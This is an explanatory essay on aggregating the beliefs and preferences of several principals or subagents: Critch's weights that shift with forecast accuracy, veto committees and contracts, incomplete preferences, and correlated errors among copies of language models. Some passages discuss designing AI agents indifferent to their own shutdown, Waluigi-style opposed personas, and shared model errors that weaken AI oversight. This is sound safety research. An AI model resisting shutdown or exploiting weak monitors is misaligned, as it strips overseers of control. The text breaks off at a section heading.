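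Desai and colleagues tested the method in FrozenLake, a small simulated grid where a robot earns a reward by reaching a goal. Their version had two kinds of goal. Principal 1 wants the robot to reach goal 1 and believes every move works as intended. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so that a move fails with probability .2 and the robot slides to a different neighbouring square. The researchers computed the robot's policy with an approximate planning method that used 331 sample points for the robot's beliefs.

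The robot first ran in a world without slips. It set off towards goal 2, but by the ninth frame it had made eight successful moves in a row, and it turned towards goal 1. Eight successes in a row have probability 1 under Principal 1's model and .8⁸ ≈ .17 under Principal 2's, so Principal 2's weight relative to Principal 1's had fallen to about a sixth of its starting value.

In the slippery world, the first move failed. Principal 1 had considered that impossible, so their weight dropped permanently to zero and the robot went to goal 2. If Principal 1 had given slips a probability of .01, the slip would have cut the ratio of their weight to Principal 2's to a twentieth of its starting value, and later successes could have partly restored it.

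To see how the deal looked to the losing principal along the way, the researchers also ran 100 simulations in that principal's model from each point on the robot's path and averaged the rewards. Principal 2 kept expecting a good result until the robot turned at frame 9, because Principal 2 thought a slip would probably happen soon, and a single slip would have given Principal 2 all the weight. After the turn, the expected reward fell sharply. Principal 1's expectations collapsed at the first slip.

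Reviewers for NIPS (2018), the conference that published the paper, wanted more varied experiments. They pointed out that the robot always knows its position, although the theory is about partly hidden states, and that it plans with models it is given instead of learning from rewards. The experiment mainly confirms that the software correctly implements a formula whose properties were already proved. It also shows that a principal can remain satisfied with a deal while losing most of their influence over the robot.

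### One prior or many

Once the principals have chosen their weights, the agent has a complete ranking of policies, and in the combined process it is an ordinary Bayesian with a single prior. With equal weights, it assigns probability .5 to the cake being red, the linear pool of Alice's and Bob's probabilities. This doesn't contradict the 1989 theorem, because the value of giving Alice the cake depends on *B*. The agent's utility function is state-dependent when states are described by colour alone.

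Critch calls *B* a fiction that creates a correlation between what is and what ought to be. In this fiction, either the world works as Alice thinks and the robot ought to serve Alice, or it works as Bob thinks and the robot ought to serve Bob. Neither of them believes this. Alice thinks her forecast is better than Bob's, but she doesn't think a red cake would make her hunger more important. Critch suggests that people who combine several outlooks may follow a similar process without noticing. When an observation shifts the weights, they could feel as if they had discovered the answer to a moral question.

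The probabilities of *B* don't measure evidence in the usual sense either. If Alice and Bob restate her utilities on a scale ten times as large, they must cut her weight from 1/2 to 1/11 to keep the same policy. The robot then behaves as before, but its forecast of a red cake falls from .5 to about .17.

Evidence doesn't settle the starting weights either. Both principals prefer one policy to another exactly when it has a higher weighted sum for every pair of positive weights. The unanimity ranking therefore corresponds to the whole range of weights, and the principals can rank the policies they disagree about by agreeing on one pair. Later observations multiply the starting odds between the principals but never erase them, as with Dick's and Jane's odds for E.

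The theorem also assumes that each principal has precise beliefs. One of the NIPS reviewers objected that people often can't give exact probabilities, and recommended models that allow for this. If Alice could say only that her probability for a red cake was between .7 and .9, a red cake would multiply her weight relative to Bob's by between 7 and 9. The robot would then have to either pick one number by some rule or use a range of weights, and a range could leave some policies unranked.

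### What the principals know about each other

Critch assumes that the principals have common knowledge of each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob might be confident in a green cake because of something he has seen, Alice has the same reason for caution as traders with private information. She might offer him some of her weight in exchange for what he knows, though the theorem doesn't cover such trades.

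In a 2020 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Critch doubted that people often have common knowledge of a disagreement. For example, two people who argue about whether AI systems should respect privacy may trace their dispute to different predictions about whether people will be distressed, then stop without checking that they mean the same thing by "distressed". In Critch's experience, longer discussion of a persistent disagreement always uncovers some confusion or difference in information. On that view, the theorem applies only approximately to people. It might fit AI systems better if they could inspect each other's models.

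Even if principals do have different priors, they may not report them honestly. Alice can gain from a false report, as Jane could when she lied about E. The shifting weights don't prevent this, though a NIPS reviewer hoped they would discourage cheating, since principals gain influence by supplying accurate models. Suppose the starting weights are equal and Alice reports a probability of .5 for red. She still gets the whole cake if it is red, and she gets half instead of none if it is green. She now expects 29 instead of 27, while Bob's expectation falls from 27 to 18.

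Eliaz and Spiegler (2007), in *A Mechanism-Design Approach to Speculative Trade*, studied whether people with private priors can still realise their gains from betting. In their model, two people can bet only on what one of them will later do. For example, a retailer should order many coats for a cold winter and few for a mild one, and would lose 10 by choosing wrongly in either case. If the retailer and a supplier disagree about the weather, they can bet on the size of the order. But if the bet changes the retailer's payment by more than 10, the retailer will order the wrong number of coats to win it.

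Within that limit, an auction can deliver all the possible gains, whatever distribution the priors come from. The two people bid for the right to receive 10 from the other if the retailer places a large order, and they share the proceeds equally. This works because cheating costs the same in both kinds of winter. If cheating costs nothing in one of them, no mechanism can deliver all the gains. *Bargaining over bets* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2009) extends the question to people who bet on a game they are about to play.

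Principals could try to manipulate a shared AI in the same way. Alice gets a utility of 0 if the cake is green and 30 if it is red, so she would want to dye a green cake red unless doing so lowered her utility by more than 30. Critch's theorem doesn't cover this, because it assumes that only the agent acts after the principals choose its policy. Critch and Russell acknowledge that principals usually keep some control over a system after building it, and leave that case to future work. Critch's model also assumes a sharp boundary between the agent and its environment, which may not exist if others can copy or simulate the agent.

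### After a principal loses the bet

Once Bob sees the red cake, he would rather split it. Critch and Russell say that contracts containing implicit bets could help negotiations succeed if the principals are still willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. Bob may not be, and the larger the prize, the more reason he has to break the deal. For example, a nation losing influence over a powerful shared AI might try to shut it down while it still could.

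How much weight a principal can lose depends on whether they learn. Critch told Filan that a principal with very inaccurate beliefs would see their weight go "down and down" as they lost one small bet after another. If this continues, the agent ends up with only the better predictor's beliefs and tastes. But Dick and Jane agree on how likely each test result is if E is true and if it is false, so their forecasts converge as the results come in, and neither loses all their weight. Their weights settle near .25 and .75 if E is true, and near .56 and .44 if it is false.

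In the interview, Critch described the rule as what people must do if they want a deal that captures every joint gain, but did not recommend it. Critch worried that someone might simply run the formula. People could then sign up because it looked good by their own beliefs, and find out later that they had lost their say because of those beliefs. Filan replied that stock markets also reward people for knowing more, and that many people seem to accept them. Critch answered that some people have protested against the results, and that a market can concentrate wealth among the few who can afford the best predictions.

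Guaranteeing Alice and Bob half of the cake each would be fairer, but by their own beliefs each would give up 7 in expected utility, and someone with a good fallback option might then refuse the deal. One NIPS reviewer doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality here, since they often prefer a fair arrangement to an efficient one that treats them unfairly. But if people value fair outcomes for their own sake, their utility functions should include that, and the best policy might be to split the cake. The stronger argument for a guarantee is that people may regret trusting their own priors, which a utility function over cake does not capture.

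### Later work on agents with several principals

By the time of the interview, a few researchers were interested in the theorem, but no group had started working on it. Most later work on shared agents concerns principals with different preferences rather than different beliefs. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) considers a robot that watches several people choose among options and then maximises the sum of their payoffs. People might choose something they don't want in order to mislead the robot, but they would then get what they chose. A follow-up with the same main title (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) shows that people's work reveals their preferences if they earn a large enough share of the rewards through their own actions. Neither result would stop Alice from misreporting her beliefs about the cake.

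The problem of different beliefs tends to appear as a qualification. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses the argument from Harsanyi's theorem for building AI that maximises a weighted sum of human preferences. It cites Critch and Russell for the point that the theorem requires common beliefs.

Recent tests of language models also use fixed priorities. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's task as maximising a weighted sum of its users' utilities, subject to rules about authority and access to information. Someone outside the system sets the weights, which don't change when one user predicts better than the others. In one test, a chief executive might order a project stopped while an engineer asks to continue it, and the model has to work out whose instructions to follow and then carry them out.

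Conflicting requests from users made nearly all of the 26 models less accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy in carrying out instructions fell from 94.2 per cent with compatible requests to 86.8 per cent with conflicting ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 86 to 62 per cent. Models also protected private information less well as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score dropped from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds. In all these tests, a fixed rule determines the right answer. An agent that followed Critch's theorem would have a harder task, because it would have to keep a separate model of the world for each user and recalculate the weights after every observation.

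*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes judging collectively controlled AI by conditions from voting theory. One of them, anonymity, forbids giving some people more weight than others. Critch's agent can meet this condition if the starting weights are equal and each person's input includes their beliefs, since swapping Alice's and Bob's entire reports would not change what the robot does. But if only preferences count as input, the robot violates anonymity once it sees the colour of the cake.

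Another condition requires that nobody be worse off for taking part. Adding Bob's expected utility to the sum never lowers the utility he expects under his own prior, as long as the others' weights stay in the same proportion to one another. He can still regret taking part once the robot has seen the cake.

Principals who each keep their own AI agent need some other way to settle disputes. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for such agents, allows for mutual agreement, an arbitration policy chosen in advance, or an arbiter whom all sides accept. A policy with shifting weights could serve as the arbitration policy, but the principals would still have to bargain over the starting weights, perhaps through their agents. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tests how well language models represent one person in dealings with another, and treats leaking secrets and giving in to pressure as separate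 failures. If Alice's agent revealed how little she would settle for, or gave in to a false deadline, she might get a lower starting weight.

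## From 2019: whether subagents contract their way to complete preferences

Critch's principals choose a whole policy before their agent does anything. Many groups instead consider options as they arise and change course only if no member objects. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth argued that such a group has incomplete preferences, yet nobody can trick it into losing money. By 2023, Wentworth had come to doubt that the group's preferences would stay incomplete. Its members can all gain by giving up some of their vetoes in advance, and the group then has a single utility function. If that is right, groups have a reason to complete their preferences. Whether they also have a reason to adopt a single prior depends on what happens when their members' forecasts differ.

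### A committee with vetoes

A committee of two shares a pizza. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. They would swap a plain pizza for either, but once they have one topping they won't swap it for the other, because the member who prefers the topping they have would object. Someone who was indifferent between the toppings would accept a swap in either direction.

Dick and Jane behave the same way if each has a veto. At 20 cents they don't buy a ticket on E, because Dick objects, and if they already own one they don't sell it, because Jane objects. Every trade they accept leaves each of them at least as well off by their own probabilities, so no outsider can lead them through a series of trades that brings them back to where they started with less money.

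Wentworth also argued the converse, that for any finite set of options and any preferences among them without cycles, there is a committee with vetoes that has exactly those preferences. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension, which is two in the pizza example. Wentworth suggested modeling people and markets as committees instead of as single utility functions. Competition eliminates systems that waste resources, but a system that sticks with what it has wastes nothing in this sense.

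That argument leaves out uncertainty. Wentworth conjectured that an unexploitable system facing uncertainty amounts to a committee of Bayesian agents, but left the problem open. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) uses a theorem by the philosopher Richard Bradley that partly addresses this problem. The theorem shows that a broad class of incomplete preferences can be represented by a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability function and a measure of desirability. Dick and Jane's unanimity ranking has the same form. But Bradley starts from axioms about preference, not from the requirement that nobody can exploit the agent.

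### The pizza contract

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares persuaded Wentworth that a veto committee misses available gains. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) explain the argument with an example in which the two of them, John and David, have to share a pizza.

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David's utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
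| John's utility | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

They get three chances to swap their current pizza for one with a random topping, and they swap only if both want to. They turn down anchovy when they have mushroom, because John objects, and pepperoni when they have anchovy, because David objects. These gaps in their shared preferences can't be treated as ties. If mushroom tied with anchovy and anchovy with pepperoni, mushroom would tie with pepperoni, but both of them prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

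Before any offers arrive, John and David could sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy and David gives up his veto on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. If they start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings, their chances of ending up with each disputed topping are as follows.

| Final topping | Both keep their vetoes | Only John gives way | Both give way | Randomised contract |
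|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | .104 | .056 | .056 | .056 |
| Anchovy | .168 | .224 | .152 | .168 |
| Pepperoni | .232 | .224 | .296 | .280 |

Cheese stays at .008 and sausage at .488 throughout. In the last column, John always gives way and David does so with probability 7/9, decided by a random draw at the signing. This probability keeps anchovy as likely as it was without a contract. The only change is that .048 of probability moves from mushroom to pepperoni, which raises each member's expected utility by .048.

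With these utilities, both would gain even if they always gave way. The draw makes the contract safe however strongly they feel about anchovy. If David valued pepperoni at 1.2 instead of 2, always giving way would leave him about .02 worse off, but the randomised contract would still leave him about .01 better off.

If the draw requires David to give way, the pair ranks sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. If it doesn't, they never swap between anchovy and pepperoni but rank both above mushroom, so their choices fit a utility function that gives both toppings the same utility. Either way, a single utility function now describes all their choices.

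Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any group that prefers B to A and does not rank C against either. The group can add a preference for C over A with one probability and for B over C with another. Raising the first probability makes C more frequent and raising the second makes it less frequent, so some combination leaves C's frequency unchanged while moving probability from A to B. A group with no such trio can treat its missing rankings as ties. They conclude that the members of a veto committee have a reason to keep contracting until the group has a utility function, and that an outsider could earn a fee by arranging the deal. They present the argument as intuitive and still in need of a rigorous version.

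As long as the members make the same forecasts, the conclusion fits Harsanyi's theorem. Adding John's and David's utilities with equal weights gives pepperoni 2.5, anchovy 2 and mushroom 1.5, the same order as in the contract.

The argument assumes that the contract is binding. When an offer of anchovy arrives, John will want to take back his veto. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) explains why he might still comply. A "resolute" agent judges complete plans when it adopts them and then carries them out, even when deviating would benefit it. If David can tell that John is such an agent, he will sign, and both will benefit. David might learn this from John's past conduct or, if they are AI agents, by simulating what John will do. The members must also know each other's tastes well enough to agree on terms. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite's theorem on bargaining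 implies that people who can hide how much they value something will sometimes miss a deal that would benefit them both.

### When the members expect different offers

John and David also have to agree on how likely each offer is. Wentworth and Lorell note that if the two disagree, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive. They suggest that bets or insurance might help, but don't work out that case.

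A game with a single offer is enough to show the difficulty. Either John and David have mushroom and the offer is anchovy, or they have anchovy and the offer is pepperoni. If they accept anchovy, John loses 1 and David gains 2. If they accept pepperoni, David loses 1 and John gains 2. If both think the two cases are equally likely, each expects to gain .5 from a contract to accept either offer.

But suppose both are pessimistic. John thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that he will be the one who has to give way, and David thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it will be David.

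| Contract | John expects | David expects |
|---|---|---|
| Both always give way | −.40 | +.20 |
| John always gives way, David two times in three | −.53 | +.40 |
| John gives way one time in four, David always | +.20 | −.40 |

The second contract keeps anchovy's frequency fixed by David's forecast, and the third keeps it fixed by John's. Each contract is fair by one forecast and a bad deal by the other. No other probabilities help, because if John gives way with probability *x* and David with probability *y*, John gains only if *y* is more than 2*x*, and David gains only if *y* is less than 4*x*/3.

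In general, let *o*_J and *o*_D be the odds that John and David each give to the case where John has to give way. Both can gain exactly when some ratio *y*/*x* satisfies

$$\tfrac12\,o_J<\frac{y}{x}<2\,o_D,$$

which requires *o*_J to be less than four times *o*_D. Here the odds are 4 and 2/3, a factor of six. Dick's and Jane's odds for E differ by a factor of about 3.9, so with these tastes they could still just strike a deal if the offer depended on E. The direction of the disagreement matters too. If each member expected the other to be the one who gives way, they would find the contract even more attractive than if they agreed.

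A side bet can save the deal. Suppose John and David each value a dollar at 1 unit of utility, and each bets $1.50 at even odds that he will be the one who has to give way. If they combine this bet with the contract to accept either offer, whoever gives way loses 1 and wins 1.50, while the other gains 2 and pays 1.50. Both end up 0.5 better off whichever offer comes, so their forecasts no longer matter. On its own, the bet would fail Gilboa and colleagues' no-betting condition, because it would rest only on a disagreement about luck. Combined with the contract, it serves as insurance and passes the condition, because both members would also want the combination under any shared forecast.

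This works only if each concession helps the member who benefits more than it hurts the member who makes it. John and David also need something besides pizza that they can divide, and neither should be able to influence which offer arrives. The insured pair then has one ranking of toppings but still has two forecasts, which the deal doesn't change.

If John and David have only their vetoes to trade, they do best to keep them. They refuse anchovy for mushroom, refuse pepperoni for anchovy, and would accept pepperoni for mushroom if anyone offered it. No utility function over toppings fits all three choices, but by their own forecasts, no contract over their vetoes would be better for both of them. Their policy is one of Critch's Pareto-optimal policies. With starting weights of 5 for John and 4 for David, an offer of anchovy shifts the weights towards John, who thought that offer more likely,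 and an offer of pepperoni shifts them towards David. So when priors differ, the pressure to contract can produce a complete ranking of policies without producing an ordinary Bayesian agent.

### Planning ahead without a contract

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has a practical reason to want incomplete preferences to last. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposes training AI agents to have preferences only between futures in which they are shut down at the same time. Such an agent would not give anything up to hasten or delay its shutdown. Wentworth and Lorell discuss an earlier version of the idea, and regarded their own argument as bad news for it.

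A single agent can also have gaps in its preferences, as in the choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Thornley counts an agent as lacking a preference wherever it would choose at random. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes people with several competing utility functions. They may first discard every option that some alternative beats, then choose among the rest by another criterion, often with some randomness. The paper adds that machine learning researchers tend to overlook such gaps when they collect preference data, and so force people to choose between options they can't compare. Training on these forced choices could give a system complete preferences without any contract.

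Thornley's main objection to Wentworth and Lorell is that the veto is only one way to act on incomplete preferences. An agent can instead compare whole sequences of trades, reject any sequence if another is at least as good by all its utility functions and better by at least one, and pick freely among the rest. Suppose a single agent has both John's and David's utility functions. It has mushroom and knows that it can swap for anchovy and then for pepperoni. The veto rule leaves it with mushroom, but comparing sequences rules out mushroom and lets it end up with either anchovy or pepperoni, so a contract would add nothing. An agent that doesn't foresee the pepperoni will miss it without knowing it, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

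Wentworth answered that an agent can look ahead without knowing which offers will come. Thornley replied that the agent can then treat the swap as a lottery. Suppose it would accept pepperoni and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of being offered it. By David's utilities, swapping mushroom for anchovy is worth 2.5 and keeping the mushroom is worth 1. By John's, both are worth 2, so the agent should swap. If the chance is 40 per cent, John's utilities favour keeping the mushroom, and the agent may do either.

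Wentworth and Lorell had also suggested that a far-sighted designer, or a training process, might set a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance. Thornley showed that this does not always help. Suppose that half the time choosing mushroom means missing a later pepperoni, and half the time choosing anchovy means missing an improved anchovy. Whichever choice the designer sets, the agent misses a better pizza half the time, just as it would if it chose at random. Setting a preference reduces these misses only if the designer knows that one situation is more common.

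An agent that picks freely whenever it has no preference could swap pepperoni for anchovy and then anchovy for mushroom, ending up with something worse than it started with. Petersen's rule prevents this by making the agent plan ahead. The agent chooses among the plans that are currently acceptable, but avoids any that was worse than another of them at an earlier point. Petersen proved that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, whether it makes a new plan at every step, reasons backwards from the end or sticks to its original plan. If it makes new plans, the result also requires that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent means to do afterwards. The agent's preferences needn't be transitive, as long as no cycle contains a strict preference.

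The rule requires the agent to remember its past options. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson objects that those options should no longer matter to it, because the mushroom is no worse than anything still on offer. He also points out that an agent could avoid the same losses by having complete preferences, so avoiding them is not in itself a reason to adopt the rule. Thornley replies that even if sticking to a plan is irrational in this sense, designers need only know whether they can train an agent to do it. That seems a fair answer for someone building an agent, though it doesn't settle what an agent ought to do.

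Wentworth had a different worry, that Petersen's rule merely completes the preferences at the start. In the game with three offers, an agent that has both utility functions and plans ahead will drop the veto policy. It can follow David's, John's or the contract's ranking throughout, or mix the contract's ranking with one of the other two. (A real committee has less freedom, since John would refuse to adopt David's ranking, which lowers his expected utility from 3.02 to 2.82.) Once the agent has picked a ranking, it behaves like an agent that had complete preferences all along. Petersen answers that several plans were acceptable and the agent chose among them arbitrarily. Similarly, a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water becomes predictable once it starts walking towards the hay, but it still doesn't prefer hay to water.

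Wentworth's argument is stronger when the agent looks ahead over more games. If the agent knows it will play twice and its utilities add up, following David's ranking tonight and John's tomorrow is worth 6.06 by David's utilities and 6.02 by John's. Using the contract's ranking both times is worth 6.11 and 6.21. So an agent that foresees both games can't pick a ranking afresh each night without risking a plan that is worse by both utilities. If it can randomise, any plan that no other plan beats maximises some fixed weighted sum of the two utilities, as with Critch's policies, and the agent carrying out that plan behaves as an agent with one utility function could. Petersen is right that the agent's preferences stay incomplete, though someone who only watched it carry out its plan might never notice. The incompleteness matters for Thornley's purpose, which is to make the agent not mind when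 it is shut down.

The gap can show when the agent meets options it had never considered. Remembering what it gave up may then force the agent to make some choices, but Petersen proves a limit on this. If the options fall into classes and the agent can compare options only within a class, it can always choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes.

Petersen's proofs assume precise beliefs, so they don't cover an agent that holds both John's and David's forecasts. Part of the result still holds, because such an agent can choose a plan that no other plan beats on both forecasts and then stick to it. In the game with one offer, that plan could be to keep both vetoes. However, Thornley has conceded that an agent with a gap may have no reason to protect it. Turning the gap into a preference would not lead the agent to do anything it now thinks worse. The replies therefore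 show that an agent can keep incomplete preferences without loss, but not that it will.

### Subagents inside a neural network

It isn't obvious that the parts of a neural network can refuse a deal, as members of a committee can. Lee and colleagues ask when such parts would all benefit from forming a whole. In their model, an agent's utility is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to an outcome. They choose this utility because training a language model raises the log-probability of the text it sees. The final layer of most networks also scores every possible output and converts the scores to probabilities. If each score is a weighted sum of contributions from several subagents, the result is a logarithmic pool of their distributions.

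In such a pool, one subagent can come close to vetoing an output. If one subagent gives an output probability .0001 and another gives it .5, the geometric average is about .007. But no subagent has an absolute veto, because by assumption each gives every output a probability above zero.

A subagent gains if its expected utility is higher under the pool than under its own distribution. For subagent *i* with distribution *P*ᵢ and a pool *P*, the gain is

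$$\Delta_i=H(P_i)-H(P)-KL(P\,\|\,P_i).$$

The entropy, *H*, measures how spread out a distribution is, and the last term measures how far the pool is from the subagent's own distribution. So a subagent gains only if the pool's entropy is lower than its own by more than this distance. In the earlier example of the film, concert and hike, pooling lowered the entropy by .014 and the distance was .008, so Dick and Jane both gained.

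The formula also explains why linear pooling can never benefit everyone. A linear average is at least as spread out as its members are on average, so the weighted sum of their gains can't be positive. With only two outcomes, logarithmic pooling can't benefit everyone either. For example, if Dick gives E a probability of .1 and Jane gives it .3, their pool gives it about .18, which is an improvement for Jane but a loss for Dick.

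With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain, but Lee and colleagues prove that this is far from automatic:

- Some sets of subagents can't all gain under any positive weights.
- If a whole does have a division from which all its parts gain, so does every whole close enough to it.
- Splitting an agent into near-copies of itself never makes all the copies strictly better off.
- An agent can gain from joining a pool while one of the subagents that make it up loses.

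Lee and colleagues apply the theory to an effect that users have noticed in language models. After training for a helpful persona, nicknamed "Luigi", it can become easier to bring out its opposite, "Waluigi". They prove that if the helpful persona gains weight, no persona that agrees with it loses weight, and the model's overall behaviour stays close to what it was, then some opposed persona must gain weight too. This follows largely from the requirement that behaviour barely changes, since something has to cancel the helpful persona's extra influence. They also prove that, for a given small change to the model, bringing out the opposed persona and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening the helpful persona alone.

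These theorems don't show which subagents a real network contains. A model's outputs alone can't identify them, because any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be written as the logarithmic pool of any number of different subagents. Lee and colleagues say that the components need not correspond to a circuit or persona identifiable in a trained model. They also assume finitely many outcomes, consider one step at a time and, for the results on personas, approximate the effect of small changes.

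The theory also doesn't explain why a network would have a single distribution. The network's final layer produces one whatever happens inside, and training changes the network's parts whether or not they benefit from the change. The theory also uses one distribution for both what a subagent wants and what it expects, so it can't represent two subagents that want the same outcome but disagree about how to bring it about.

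## From 2023: whether copies of one AI model share a prior

Dick and Jane could also be two copies of the same language model, a network that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. In 2023 Yilun Du and colleagues proposed having several copies answer a question and then debate it. If the copies share a prior, they can settle any disagreement about E by exchanging what they have read. By Harsanyi's theorem, they could then act as one Bayesian agent even if their users had given them different goals.

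### What copies have in common

Copies of a model have identical weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. Given the same input, they compute the same probabilities for the next word, apart from small variations in how the hardware does the arithmetic. Their answers can still differ because a model usually picks its words at random according to those probabilities. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) mention in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* that answers can also vary because two runs may retrieve different material.

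Aaronson points out in *The Complexity of Agreement* that people with a common prior would have to agree on how to weigh every kind of evidence and on how likely each reading of an ambiguous sentence is. Copies of one model come much closer to this than people do, because the same weights process the same sentence in the same way.

If we treat the weights as the prior and the whole input as the evidence, copies share a prior about texts, but Dick and Jane need one about events. Suppose we tell Dick to answer as a sceptic. That instruction is not evidence about E, so a Bayesian agent would not change its forecast, but a language model may well do so. The useful question is therefore whether copies' forecasts differ only because they have different evidence about E.

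An experiment by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, helps to separate evidence from a changed prior. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, whether it would say various statements that fit a persona, such as a psychopath's. They pushed the model towards the persona by putting up to 128 example answers in the prompt, by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations (a method called steering), or both. If *c* is the persona, *c*′ its absence and *x* the examples, Bayes' rule gives

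$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=\log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')}+\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}.$$

Examples change the last term, the evidence, and steering changes the term before it, the prior. The Bayesian model's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at .98 with the network's probabilities. The model departs from Bayes' rule in one way, because it has to count each new example for less than the one before to fit the data. It was also tested on personas, and forecasts of events might behave differently.

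The same distinction can be applied to other differences between copies.

| What differs | What it acts like | What would remove the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, search results, written memories | different information | giving both copies all the text |
| Random choice of words | noise | averaging many answers from each copy |
| An assigned role, or the wording of the question | often a different prior | using the same role and wording |
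| An assigned goal or attitude to risk | a different utility function | nothing, but the group can weight the goals |
| Steering or further training | a different prior | undoing the change, or making it in both |

Further training is the hardest case to classify. A copy that trains on a thousand resolved forecasts has learned something about the world, so in one sense it has more information. But it can't explain the change in its weights to another copy. Unless the other copy can get the training data and learn the same thing from it, the two will keep disagreeing even after they have told each other everything they can.

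In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), ten copies of GPT-5.2 trade with one another and differ in both information and taste. Each copy receives a private signal, and the prompt describes half of them as having a high tolerance for risk and half a medium one. Neither difference requires the copies to have different priors.

### How often models are wrong together

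Researchers have mostly measured how often models make the same mistakes, which is easier to measure than a prior. Overall agreement would be a poor measure, since two accurate models agree mainly because both are right.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random choices. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company, or with the same base architecture, agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

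Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}.$$

They computed agreement from the probabilities that two models gave each option, so .49 and .51 counted as near agreement even though they led to opposite answers. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group that came from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped.

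Choosing models from different families does little to reduce shared errors. If two models each accept a fifth of false claims and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is .04 + .16ρ. Cutting ρ from .36 to .26 lowers this share by only 1.6 percentage points. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports that drop in correlation when models were paired across families, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations. The share of false claims that both accepted fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of classifier, it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

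A standard formula converts such correlations into a number of independent opinions. If the errors of any two of *N* members have correlation ρ, the group is worth

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent members, which never exceeds 1/ρ however many join. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Even this number can be too generous. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that on open-ended problems, correlations between pairs understate how often all the models fail together by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3.

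Copies of one model are even more alike. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions that required a rough numerical estimate. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had four small models choose between a true answer and a falsehood, such as a common misconception.

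| | Error correlation between copies | Between different models | What a group is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | .91 | .59 | 30 copies: 1.10; 30 answers from different models: 1.65 |
| Begin and colleagues | .68 | .40 | 10 copies: 1.42; 10 answers from different models: 2.19 |

The copies in the first study did not influence one another. On any given question, their answers scattered independently around the model's average answer, but that average was usually far from the truth. Fortuna and Bertalanič write the expected squared error of an average of *N* answers as

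$$\mu^2+A+\frac{B}{N},$$

where μ is the model's overall bias, *A* is the variance between questions of the error that all copies share, and *B* is the variance of single answers around the model's average. More copies shrink only the last term, and for the median model *A* was about 91 per cent of *A* + *B*. A team of thirty reduced the typical size of the error by just 1.7 per cent.

Averaging copies is more useful when single answers vary a lot. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that the average of ten runs of one forecasting system did much better than a single run, though most of the benefit came from the first few. This is consistent with the formula, whose result depends on the size of *B*. The models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested were also fairly small and could reason only briefly, so the balance could be different for larger models.

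Questions without a right answer also produce similar responses. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79 per cent of cases, the answers from one model had an average similarity above .8, on a scale where answers to unrelated requests scored between .1 and .2. Answers from different models averaged between .71 and .82. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are a weak baseline. When they compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent of pairs scored above .8. The original pairs scored above .8 two or three times as often, so some of the effect remains. It is little evidence about beliefs, however, because answers can be similar without being forecasts, as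 when most models asked for a metaphor for time compare it to a river.

### Copies that debate and bet

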